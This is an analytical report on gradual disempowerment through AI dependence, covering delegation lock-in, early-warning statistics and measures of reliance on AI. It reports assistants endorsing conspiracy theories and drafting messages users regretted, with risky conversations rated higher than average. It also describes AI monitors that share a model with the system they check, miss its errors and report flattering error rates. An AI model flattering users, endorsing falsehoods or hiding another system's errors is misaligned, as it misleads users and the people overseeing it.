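| All ten skip the check (P) | 10 |
| It checks, the other nine skip (S) | 12 |

Each insurer saves two hours by skipping the check, whatever the others do. But if all ten skip it, each ends up seven hours worse off than if all had checked. None of them wanted this result, and none could have predicted it from its own timesheets, which record the hours it saved by skipping the check but not the nine hours the others lost because of it.

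In Hila's account, the damage grows as more people delegate. Errors get into documents that other people rely on, and those people are losing the practice they would need to spot them. If n is the share of people who delegate, the value of delegating to any one of them is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where P(n) now stands for the quality of the results, C for the effort they take and r for the benefit of working the same way as everyone else. Past some level of adoption, quality starts to fall, but U can keep rising if r is large enough. Say C is 1, r is 0.6, and quality falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as the share of delegators grows from half to everyone. U then rises from 1.2 to 1.3, so users would find delegation more worthwhile than ever while its results got worse. Careful users eventually stop checking too, because they can't keep up with those who don't, and Hila calls this outcome delegation lock-in.

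The model isn't based on data, and the order of the payoffs is an assumption. If each insurer had to compensate the others for its errors, it would lose ten hours by skipping a check, and all of them would check. So the model applies best where the person who skips the check doesn't bear the consequences of the mistake. Hila accepts that a minority may keep checking, or that institutions may impose audits and require people to disclose their use of AI. Errors could also become so common that delegation lock-in breaks down.

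### Good results and falling influence

Managers and ministers mostly judge a change by its results, and the results may be good. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage at which people stay prosperous while their say in events shrinks. The economy grows quickly, and government payments or investment income may keep people well off. In a simple model in the paper, even wages rise for a while before they collapse. When AI systems run much of the state, crime and petty corruption may fall and public services may improve.

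Crime figures could mislead more than growth figures, because the same cause can reduce both crime and people's influence. A surveillance system good enough to predict burglaries might also predict protests, and a government that used it would have safer streets and less reason to listen to its citizens. Crime also falls for harmless reasons, so people could not tell from falling crime alone whether this was happening.

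No country has gone through this process with AI. The nearest precedent that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such states suggest that people can be well off and have little political influence. But they are weak evidence that people would fail to notice losing that influence, since residents of a rich oil monarchy generally know whether they can vote the government out. The loss would be harder to see in a country that still held elections but whose politicians followed AI advice they could not assess.

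The evidence about individuals is more direct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that did not fit their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average. A company that trained its assistant to win approval could therefore make the problem slightly worse while the assistant's ratings improved.

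In about 50 cases, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that the assistant had endorsed, and then acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief afterwards and expressed no regret. In another 50 or so cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written, and many regretted it immediately, possibly because a message gets a reply, while a false belief may go unchallenged for years. The data only include regret expressed in the same conversation, so some of the believers may have changed their minds later.

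### Divided responsibility

Even if every organisation carefully monitors its own dependence, there may be nobody monitoring the total. For example, a town might have three insurers, each with a team that can settle claims by hand. The first closes its team and plans to borrow clerks from the other two in an emergency. A year later the second does the same, relying on the third. The third, which never promised to act as a reserve, then closes its team to save money. Nobody is responsible for counting the clerks across all three firms. An inspector who visited each firm on the day of its decision would have found nothing wrong, but the town can no longer settle claims by hand.

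Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about society as a whole, where companies, governments and individuals each follow their own incentives. They add that fixing the problem in one area can move it to another. If AI takes over most work, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would depend on the state for income while the state no longer needed their taxes. The officials responsible for household incomes could truthfully report success, because monitoring the balance of power between citizens and the state is not part of their job.

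The problem of divided responsibility can be solved, though. No single firm can see GDP either, but governments learned to calculate it. The United States began compiling national income figures in the 1930s, after officials had faced the Depression without them. Kulveit and colleagues want something similar for human influence, including measures of how changes in one area affect the others.

### AI systems as monitors

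Anyone who took on the job of watching would probably have to give much of it to AI. If one conversation in a thousand were severely harmful, a person would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Sharma and colleagues instead used Clio, a tool in which language models classify and summarise conversations so that researchers don't need to read people's private messages. Without such a tool, nobody would have known how common these cases were.

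The tool was meant to flag users who treated the AI as their master, but it also flagged some who had told the AI to call them master. The researchers noticed because the error was obvious in the summaries. They would have had much more trouble noticing a type of harm that the tool consistently missed, because those conversations would never have reached them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the same difficulty in government, where AI may make decisions too complex for people to review without more AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a financial motive, arguing that institutions that see human judgement as a slow and expensive step will cut it to save money. On this view, closer attention from officials would not be enough, because the institution would still have a reason to do without them. This is a prediction about AI systems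 much more capable than present ones.

A poor monitor can make a system look better than a good monitor would. Suppose an AI system decides claims for an office and gets 4 percent of them wrong, and a second AI system reviews its decisions. If the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, it reports an error rate of 3.6 percent and misses errors in 0.4 percent of claims. Now suppose both systems were built from the same model and tend to make the same mistakes, so the reviewer catches only two errors in ten. It then reports an error rate of 0.8 percent and misses errors in 3.2 percent of claims. A manager who saw only the reported rates would think the second arrangement was far better. The office can estimate how many errors the reviewer missed by having people re-examine a random sample of the claims it approved, but only while the office still employs people who can tell a good decision from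 a bad one.

### The objection that people are already alarmed

People argue about this change constantly, which may seem to conflict with the claim that they don't notice it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating the public as passive. Jedlička argues that these scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in surveys that show a divided public, hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise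 than the machine-breakers were.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would move in the same direction, because the United States, the European Union and China have different institutions. The paper mainly proposes that the expectation of very advanced AI could transform politics before the AI arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive.

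Jedlička is right that a story in which nobody resists is hard to believe, but resistance can come too late or fail. The machine-breakers understood what was happening to their trades, yet Jedlička acknowledges that their direct effect was often short-lived. Jedlička also concedes that nobody can predict when upheavals will come, that a long quiet decline could precede a sudden revolt, and that a defeated revolt might delay change for decades.

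Kulveit and colleagues' argument also doesn't depend on people being unaware of the process. They ask whether people would notice it and coordinate to stop it, and their answer is mostly about coordination. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder to act even on a problem that everyone could see.

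Widespread alarm is also weak evidence of when a threshold is crossed, because it helps only if people are more alarmed near the threshold than far from it. Fear of losing one's job to AI could be just as strong ten years before employers become unable to manage without AI as ten years after. A survey of that fear alone would therefore not show whether employers had reached that point.

Society as a whole already knows that a large change is under way, but the main thing people lack is a way to locate the threshold. Specialists can't locate it either, and Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds for human influence among the open research questions. Unawareness is a more serious problem inside a single organisation, because memories are short there too and few outsiders are watching. Where Hila's payoffs apply, even knowing the exact date of the threshold would not be enough, since each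 user would still gain by carrying on.

An organisation that can't find the threshold can still choose a limit in advance. Liu and colleagues recommend this for climate change, saying campaigners should define a clear level of unacceptable conditions instead of warning that things are slowly getting worse. The insurance office could have decided in its first year to always employ at least six people able to settle a claim without the AI system. Six might have been too many or too few, but the number would have stayed the same as memories faded, and the manager would have had to report any drop below it.

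## Statistical warning signs of an approaching threshold

A fixed limit, such as six trained clerks, is a guess at where the threshold lies. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, which is a better clue. Scientists call this critical slowing down and look for it in lakes, ocean currents and brain recordings. In principle it appears in ordinary measurements, so an observer can look for it without knowing where the threshold is.

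*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) compares a system to a ball in a well. When the sides are steep, the ball soon rolls back to the bottom after a knock. As the threshold approaches, the well gets shallower and the ball takes longer to return. At the threshold, the well disappears and the ball rolls away to settle somewhere else.

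An insurance office with a backlog behaves in a similar way. If new claims keep five clerks busy, an office of twelve has seven free to clear the backlog after a storm. An office of six has only one, so clearing the same backlog takes seven times as long. With five clerks, the backlog never shrinks. As long as the office has more than five, it eventually settles every claim, and its yearly totals look normal.

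### How slower recovery shows in data

Let x(t) be a system's distance from its normal level at time t. The simplest model of its recovery is

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise,

where φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later, and the noise stands for new disturbances. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, show that φ is roughly e^λ, where λ is the system's recovery rate. In a stable system λ is negative. It rises to zero at the threshold, so φ rises to 1.

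As φ rises, each value resembles the last more closely, which analysts measure as autocorrelation. The fluctuations also grow, because old disturbances are still fading when new ones arrive. If the noise has variance σ², the variance V of x must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

| φ | Steps until half a disturbance has faded | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
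| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Variance can also rise because the disturbances themselves get larger, even when no threshold is near. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that such a process can get almost the highest possible score on the usual test for a rising trend. Because variance climbs ever more steeply near a threshold, Masuda's method raises an alarm only when a steepening curve fits the data much better than a straight line.

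In 100 simulated runs of one system, the method always gave a warning before the system reached the threshold. But each run provided 100 measurements at each of up to 50 settings, and the earliest warnings estimated the threshold to be much closer than it was.

### The amount of data needed

The standard error of an estimate of φ (the typical size of its random error) is about √((1 − φ²)/n) for n observations. Suppose φ is 0.8 and an observer wants to rule out 0.9 at two standard errors. The standard error then has to be 0.05, so n has to be 0.36/0.0025, or 144, which is twelve years of monthly figures.

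Even this assumes that φ stays at 0.8 throughout. Showing that it rose from 0.8 in one period to 0.9 in the next would take about 220 months of data in each period, or about 37 years in total.

Mass use of chatbots began in late 2022, so there were about 48 monthly figures by the end of 2026. If the true φ was 0.8, two standard errors either side would give a range from 0.63 to 0.97. Half of a disturbance fades in six weeks if φ is 0.63, but takes two years to fade if φ is 0.97.

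Measuring a slow process more often helps only a little, because the process barely changes from one day to the next. Daily measurements would shorten the twelve years to just under eleven. They help much more with processes that recover within days.

### The record on real systems

*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* describes one of the clearest successes for statistical warning signs. In six experiments, researchers added nutrients to whole lakes and tracked algal pigments and oxygen. They compared the variability and autocorrelation of these measurements with those from an untreated lake. Algae bloomed in five of the experiments, and in all but one instance at least one indicator gave a warning before the peak. Larger blooms came with more warnings.

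Using several indicators made a detection more likely, so the result looks slightly stronger than it is. The study's design helped more, because the researchers knew what was pushing the lakes towards a bloom and could compare them with an untouched lake. Researchers studying AI adoption have no untouched economy for comparison.

Dakos and colleagues reviewed twenty years of such research and found that most indicators did well in most case studies. But *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) found that most indicators did no better than chance on real lake data. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, 2019) examined long brain recordings from 28 people and found no slowing before 105 seizures. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose their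 cases. A study that starts from a known collapse can show that a signal came first, but not how often the same signal appears when no collapse follows.

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (November 2026), Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues ask whether this signal can exist in a honeybee colony, whether anyone could detect it in realistic data, and whether it predicts which colonies will collapse.

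In three mathematical models, a bee colony shrinks as more of its foragers die and disappears once their death rate reaches a critical value. Theory predicts that the colony recovers from disturbances more slowly as the rate nears that value. To test whether this slowing could be detected, the researchers simulated colonies at ten death rates, increasing toward the critical value. With 365 days of data at each rate, no lasting signal appeared, however often they sampled. With up to 10,000 days, clear signals appeared after about 1,600 days at each rate, provided the samples were less than 100 days apart. A beekeeper would therefore need more than four years of data at every stage of the decline, but an infested colony can collapse within one or two years.

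Researchers used temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy, five treated against a parasitic mite and five left untreated. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the untreated ones collapsed. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the untreated hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. Someone who looked only at the untreated hives might therefore have concluded that the indicators worked.

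The table shows how well each trend distinguished collapsing hives from surviving ones. A score of 1 means that every collapsing hive showed a stronger trend than every surviving one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Trend | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

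Ten hives are too few for a firm conclusion. Four collapsing and six surviving hives make only 24 pairs, so reversing the ranking of one pair would change a score by about 0.04. Still, mean temperature did better than either of the more sophisticated indicators on both datasets. Proverbio and colleagues suggest this is because, in their models, the colony shrinks steadily before it collapses, so its average condition is itself a warning sign.

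### Signals that come too late

A missing warning signal is not good evidence of safety. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, September 2026) showed that fast, stable parts of a system can mask the part that is weakening. A measurement usually mixes the two, and the constant variance from the stable parts hides the growing variance from the weakening part until the threshold is close.

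Suppose an observer raises the alarm once variance has risen by 50 percent. By their formula, if all the variance comes from the weakening part, the alarm comes when 44 percent of the original distance to the threshold remains. If nine tenths of the starting variance comes from stable fluctuations, only 3 percent remains. In an insurance office, ordinary variation in the number of claims could hide a slower recovery in the same way.

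Warnings can also come late when one system drives another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) models a slow system that drives a faster one. When the slow system crosses its threshold, it can cause the fast one to tip too. In some of these cases, warning signs appear in the fast system only while the slow one is already tipping.

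If the market for claims software took years to shift and one office could replace its staff in months, the office's records might look stable until the market had started to shift. An observer would therefore do better to watch the market.

Ashwin and colleagues also explain that a correctly measured trend can lead to a wrong prediction, because the prediction assumes that the trend will continue, while the pressure on the system may ease. In one of their simulations, the pressure rose almost to the threshold and then fell back, and the method predicted a collapse that did not happen. Even in their simplest case, where the pressure only rose, accuracy fell quickly as predictions extended further ahead.

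### Changes that give no such warning

Critical slowing down occurs only when conditions shift slowly and weaken the forces that hold a system in place. It gives no warning of a sudden shock, because nothing weakens beforehand. If an insurer's entire claims team left at once for a competitor, earlier backlog records would contain no sign of the departure.

Chance jumps are different because a system with two stable states can stay equally resilient for years until an unusually large random disturbance pushes it from one to the other. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) therefore distinguishes how fast a system recovers from how easily it escapes. Between two settings in one of its experiments, recovery time roughly doubled, while the distance to the edge of the stable region halved. An observer worried about jumps needs to know that distance and can't get it from measuring recovery.

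Conditions can also change faster than a system can adapt. An office that had ten years to turn its clerks into skilled reviewers of AI decisions might manage it, but with only one year to adjust to the same technology, it might lose them all. Fang and colleagues argue that the usual methods fail in such cases because the system is no longer fluctuating around a settled level. Dakos and colleagues allow that changes of this kind could give some warning, but agree that chance jumps probably would not.

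The signals can also give false alarms. Dakos and colleagues point out that the same signals precede smooth changes that have no abrupt threshold. An alarm therefore means little without some idea of how common abrupt thresholds are.

### Which kind AI adoption resembles

The theory requires the pressure on a system to change much more slowly than the system responds, but with AI the pressure has changed faster. By Park and colleagues' measure, a single model generation, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, took AI from far below their threshold to roughly level with it. At their forgetting rates for doctors and for school mathematics, complete delegation would take between several months and more than a century to halve a skill. The pressure also changes in steps, because new models arrive as separate releases. AI adoption therefore looks more like a series of shocks, or a change too fast for the system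 to follow, than a slow approach to a threshold.

Lock-in between competing technologies may not produce slowing either. In Arthur's model, nothing pulls one technology's lead over the other back towards a normal level, so φ is 1 from the start and cannot rise. After lock-in, every buyer makes the same choice, so the random fluctuations in sales stop, whereas the warning sign would be growing fluctuations.

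Some parts of the process are slow enough for the theory to apply. Experienced staff retire over decades, professional schools change their courses every few years, and public agencies sign long contracts. If a profession took longer after each bad year to return to its usual number of trainees, that could be a real warning, but collecting 144 observations from a yearly count would take more than a century.

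Some evidence suggests that technology adoption can also produce these signals. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) applied the same indicators to daily data on views of online adverts for used electric cars in Britain from 2018 to 2023. They considered the threshold desirable because crossing it would mean a lasting move away from petrol. According to Air Quality News, they concluded that public interest was close to a tipping point and might already have passed it in some price ranges.

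That uncertainty matters for AI, because a signal is of little use for keeping a change reversible if it doesn't show whether the threshold is near or already past. Advert views also take little effort and are easy to reverse, since a buyer can go back to looking at petrol cars the next day. An office that has let its clerks go can't rehire them that quickly.

### The proposal to watch skill data

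Park and colleagues suggest monitoring people's skills for slower recovery and rising variance, which they think could warn that their threshold is near. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might detect gradual disempowerment in armed forces before its worst effects, once researchers have defined the process clearly.

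In Park and colleagues' own model, however, skill is the wrong indicator. When people have nearly full skill and delegate almost nothing, a temporary rise in delegation fades at a rate of γ(1 − K), where K is again AI capability and γ is how strongly people react to the AI's advantage. That rate falls as AI improves. But if delegation stays at zero, a small loss of skill recovers at a rate of about α, the speed of learning, regardless of AI capability. The slowing therefore starts in delegation and affects skill only indirectly, and in test scores it is mixed with everything else that affects them.

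An office could check for this warning sign after a busy season in which the AI system took on extra claims, by recording how long the clerks took to take those claims back. In the model, raising K from 0.5 to 0.85 makes this take 3.3 times as long.

Even that would be a poor guide to the threshold, because the rate γ(1 − K) reaches zero only when K is 1, well above the simulated threshold of 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to chance jumps, the kind of change least likely to be preceded by warning signs.

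The signal also disappears after the threshold is crossed. Once people in the model depend completely on AI, the better the AI is, the faster they return to full delegation after an outage. Because dependence is also a stable state, an observer who checked only the speed of recovery would think the system was healthy and resilient.

School test scores could not reveal the slowing in any case, because there are too few rounds of them. PISA, the international test that Park and colleagues used, had eight rounds of mathematics scores between 2003 and 2025, so the standard error of φ would be about 0.2.

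Online exercises produce far more data. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues analysed 1.67 million attempts at mathematics problems by 9,401 pupils who stopped practising early. They tracked six indicators for each pupil, including variability and autocorrelation, and found warnings in 88.2 percent of cases.

This figure is weak evidence that the warnings are predictive, because every pupil in the sample stopped early. The honeybee study, by contrast, could check whether healthy hives gave the same signals. Saqr and colleagues also cite the timing of the warnings, 78 percent of which came in the second half of a pupil's work. But their method starts with a window of 50 problems, and the average pupil solved only 178, so it could hardly have found any warnings in the first quarter. Slightly fewer warnings came in the last quarter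 than in the third, and 59 percent of the pupils whose warnings all came in the first half went on to get better scores.

The study was right to analyse each pupil separately. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that people keep most of their unaided skill until they have delegated a certain amount, and then lose it sharply. Because that amount differs from person to person, the average for a large group could fall smoothly even if every member's skill dropped suddenly. Researchers would therefore have to test the same people repeatedly without AI. Collecting 144 results per person at one test a week would take nearly three years, though averaging the estimates of φ from many people would shorten this if they all recovered at similar speeds.

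A fall in average skill is much easier to detect than a change in how skill fluctuates. If 150 clerks from many offices took a test without AI this year and another 150 took it next year, a fall in the pass rate from 80 to 70 percent would stand out at two standard errors. This comparison would take one year instead of twelve, though it would not show how close the threshold was. The average was also the best predictor in the beehives.

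## Dependence on AI as an indicator

Dependence on an AI system is how much people would lose, and for how long, if they could no longer use it. Most published figures on reliance measure how much people use AI instead, because few employers test how their staff perform without it.

Suppose two firms each do 90 percent of a task with the same AI system, and it stops working for both on the same morning. Output at both falls to 10 percent of normal. After a five-day working week, one firm is back at 80 percent because it kept people who know the work and an account with a second supplier. The other has only reached 20 percent. If y(t) is output t days after the failure, as a share of normal output, then by day T a firm has lost

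L(T) = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − y(t)) dt

days of normal work. The table assumes that output rises steadily through the first week and then stays level.

| Time without the system | Days of work lost by the firm that reaches 80 percent | Days of work lost by the firm that reaches 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 1 week | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| 4 weeks | 5.75 | 16.25 |

The firms' usage figures were identical before the failure, and even a one-day outage would reveal little difference between them. To tell them apart, an observer has to find out whether each firm's employees can still do the work themselves and whether another supplier could take over.

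### How much work people hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index regularly publishes figures on how people use its AI assistant Claude. The index classifies a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction, perhaps asks for corrections, and contributes little else, and as augmented if the user and Claude work on the task together.

In November 2025 Anthropic classified 45 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer site, as automated and 52 percent as assisted. Automated use had been more common in its previous report. By February 2026 the assisted share was 53 percent, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate far more. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77 percent of their traffic as automated.

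These figures don't show a steady move towards delegation, but they are a poor measure of total delegation. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the automated share of business traffic had fallen sharply, while programming work kept moving into that traffic from the consumer site. Much of this work came through Claude Code, a programming agent that splits one job into many small requests. The index counts each request as a separate task, so the share can change because the unit of counting has changed.

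The consumer figures can also stay the same while delegation grows elsewhere. Suppose a firm's staff have 100 conversations a week on the consumer site, 47 of them automated. A year later, their use of the site is unchanged, but the firm's software also sends Claude 300 tasks a week, 77 percent of them automated. The automated share of all the firm's AI work has risen from 47 to about 70 percent, while the consumer figure is still 47 percent.

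In June, Anthropic (2026) compared how much people leave to Claude's judgement in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the gap arose because people left more to Claude on the same kinds of task. For a blog post, the median conversation in the chat and office products took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session contained one request.

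Anthropic's programmers delegate more of their work to AI than almost anyone. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, later amended, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September. Each engineer added over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

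Even these two numbers leave open whether engineers write less code themselves than they used to. If Claude's share is 90 percent and output is 45 times the old level, people write the other 10 percent, which is 4.5 times what an engineer added in 2024. If Claude's share is 98 percent, they write 0.9 times as much. (This assumes that both figures count code in the same way.)

It is also unclear how going back would affect Anthropic. At their 2024 pace, its engineers would produce about 2 percent of what they produce now. That loss would be ruinous by today's standards, yet Anthropic managed with the same output in 2024. However, it now has much more code to maintain, and its staff wrote little of the recent code.

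Hiring and reading time are better indicators of whether an organisation could return to working without AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic was also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers had come to value judgement and autonomy more relative to technical expertise.

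Other firms may be doing something similar. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. As with the insurance office's trainees, a fall in junior hiring can be an early sign of dependence, but it isn't proof, because firms also hire fewer juniors when business is bad.

Conversation records contain signs of a more personal dependence. Sharma and colleagues found each kind of severe case they looked for, such as a conversation that could leave the user with false beliefs, in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But severe vulnerability, which makes such harm more likely, appeared in about one in 300. Risky conversations were most common when the topic was relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users asked the assistant what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent its text almost unchanged,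 and came back for the next message, sometimes more than a hundred times in one conversation.

Such users may well be dependent, but a transcript can't show whether they could have written the messages alone. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they could not follow one person over months.

Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models caused the rise, since different people may have started giving feedback. Suppose 1 percent of light users' conversations and 5 percent of heavy users' are risky. If heavy users' share of the feedback grows from 10 to 30 percent, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 2.2 percent, even though nobody's behaviour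 has changed.

### Whether people can still do the work

Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage records. Of these users, 68 percent said that they learned more with AI, and those who automated the most said so about as often as the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill. The sample was also unusual, since about 30 percent worked in computing, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Testing people without AI is a better check, and researchers have run a few such tests.

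One of the best-known studies of dependence on AI concerns doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, which is a drop of 21 percent from the original rate.

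The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall, such as a heavier workload or a change in which patients the doctors examined without AI. It also did not follow the doctors through a long period without AI to see whether their detection rate recovered. Such a follow-up would need only about 420 examinations in each period for a return from 22.4 to 28.4 percent to equal two standard errors. But the doctors would have to work without AI for months, and if AI helps them find adenomas, some patients would be worse off.

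To control for outside causes, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes at a Turkish secondary school to three groups. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, using only their books and notes, using GPT-4 as well, or using a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers. Pupils with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better in practice than the book group, but scored 17 percent lower than that group in an exam taken without AI. Pupils who got hints did 127 percent better in practice than the book group and about as well in the exam.

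These pupils were still learning the material, so the lower marks mean they had learned less. That is a different problem from experienced people losing a skill, and a different remedy might work. For example, the insurance office could give its older clerks regular practice and still have no trainees.

Programmers who used AI while working with an unfamiliar software library also learned less about it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a new library. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it. The AI group averaged 50 percent on the test, and the others averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

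Programmers who asked the AI assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions. A single session with an unfamiliar library also can't show what happens to programmers with ten years' experience, or whether the AI users would have caught up within a week.

All three studies found worse results without AI, but none tested the same people again after months of working without it. They measured how much performance dropped when the AI was taken away, but not how long the drop would last, which is also part of dependence.

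Park and colleagues write that the pupils who got hints recovered fully, and present this as early evidence on recovery. But they also report that hints had prevented any decline, so these pupils had nothing to recover from.

Estimates of how fast skills fade also rest on thin evidence. Park and colleagues' forgetting rates fit the formula

share of skill lost = 1 − e^(−βt),

which describes people who delegate all of their work for a time t and forget at a rate β. In each of four fields they chose the β that reproduced a single loss.

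| Skill | What researchers observed | Loss that Park and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Exam marks 17 percent lower after four sessions | 17 percent |
| Bowel examination | Detection rate down 21 percent after 12 weeks | 21 percent |
| Finding one's way | A correlation of −0.68 between satellite navigation (GPS) use and spatial memory over three years | About 30 percent |
| Flying | 38 percent of pilots failed basic awareness tasks | 38 percent |

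Park and colleagues accept that the formula can reproduce any loss, because it has one rate to choose and only one number to explain. The last two conversions are also doubtful. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, not how much either has declined. The share of pilots who fail doesn't measure the size of their loss either. If the pass mark were 70 and every pilot's score fell from 75 to 69, all of them would fail after losing 8 percent of their score.

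### Whether another supplier could take over

A firm whose staff can no longer do the work may still cope if it can change suppliers. Financial supervisors already collect data on this, because the failure of one technology company could disrupt many banks at once. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set out indicators for reliance on AI suppliers. They cover how critical a service is, how few companies provide it and how easily its users could replace it.

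In a survey published by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, 75 percent of the financial firms that answered already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17 percent in 2022. The three largest cloud suppliers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud suppliers that firms named, and the equivalent shares were 44 percent for model suppliers and 33 percent for data suppliers. The survey came before most firms had AI agents, so these figures are probably a poor guide to reliance at the end of 2026.

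Market concentration is a separate matter from how hard a supplier is to replace. A supplier with half the market may be easy to replace if its rivals offer nearly the same service. It may be harder to replace one that has only a single customer but has built something nobody else understands.

A count of direct suppliers can also miss a supplier that they share. Suppose a bank buys equal amounts of software from five companies, so each provides 20 percent. If four of them run their products on the same AI model, 80 percent of the software the bank buys depends on that model's developer, and the bank may not know it.

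The European Union asks financial firms about replacement more directly. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, they record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether they have an exit plan, whether they could bring the work back in-house, and how badly a halt in the service would affect them. Few other official records come as close to measuring dependence rather than use.

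In November 2025, European supervisors used these registers to name 19 critical suppliers. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. But the registers contain the firms' own judgements, and a firm can write an exit plan without testing it. Only supervisors receive them, so outside researchers can't compare them with what happens when a firm changes supplier.

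Firms that use AI to write their own software can look less dependent than they are. For example, an insurer might replace its supplier's claims software with a program written by a programming agent. The supplier then disappears from the insurer's records, and the insurer owns the new code, but it now relies on an outside company's AI (Klotz 2026, *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*). By common estimates, 60 to 80 percent of the lifetime cost of business software comes after the initial development. The insurer may therefore need the agent, or people who understand what it wrote, for as long as it uses the software.

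### How lock-in can weaken checks on a supplier

A customer that can't easily leave may also have less reason to check what its supplier does. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system and a customer that has built the system into its work. The seller chooses how open the system is to inspection (t) and how much effort to put into preventing harm (e). The customer sees both choices and then decides how closely to monitor the system (m).

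The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the chance if the seller makes no effort. The chance of getting evidence that a regulator could act on is

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),

where α and β here set how much openness and monitoring contribute.

Evidence is worth little to a customer that can neither win compensation nor credibly threaten to leave. In the model, good evidence lets the customer recover a share δ/(1 + s) of its losses, where s is the cost of switching suppliers and δ is the share it could recover if switching were free. At s = 9, it recovers a tenth as much as at s = 0. The customer therefore monitors less as switching gets more expensive, which leaves the regulator with less evidence. The seller then expects fewer penalties and does less to prevent harm.

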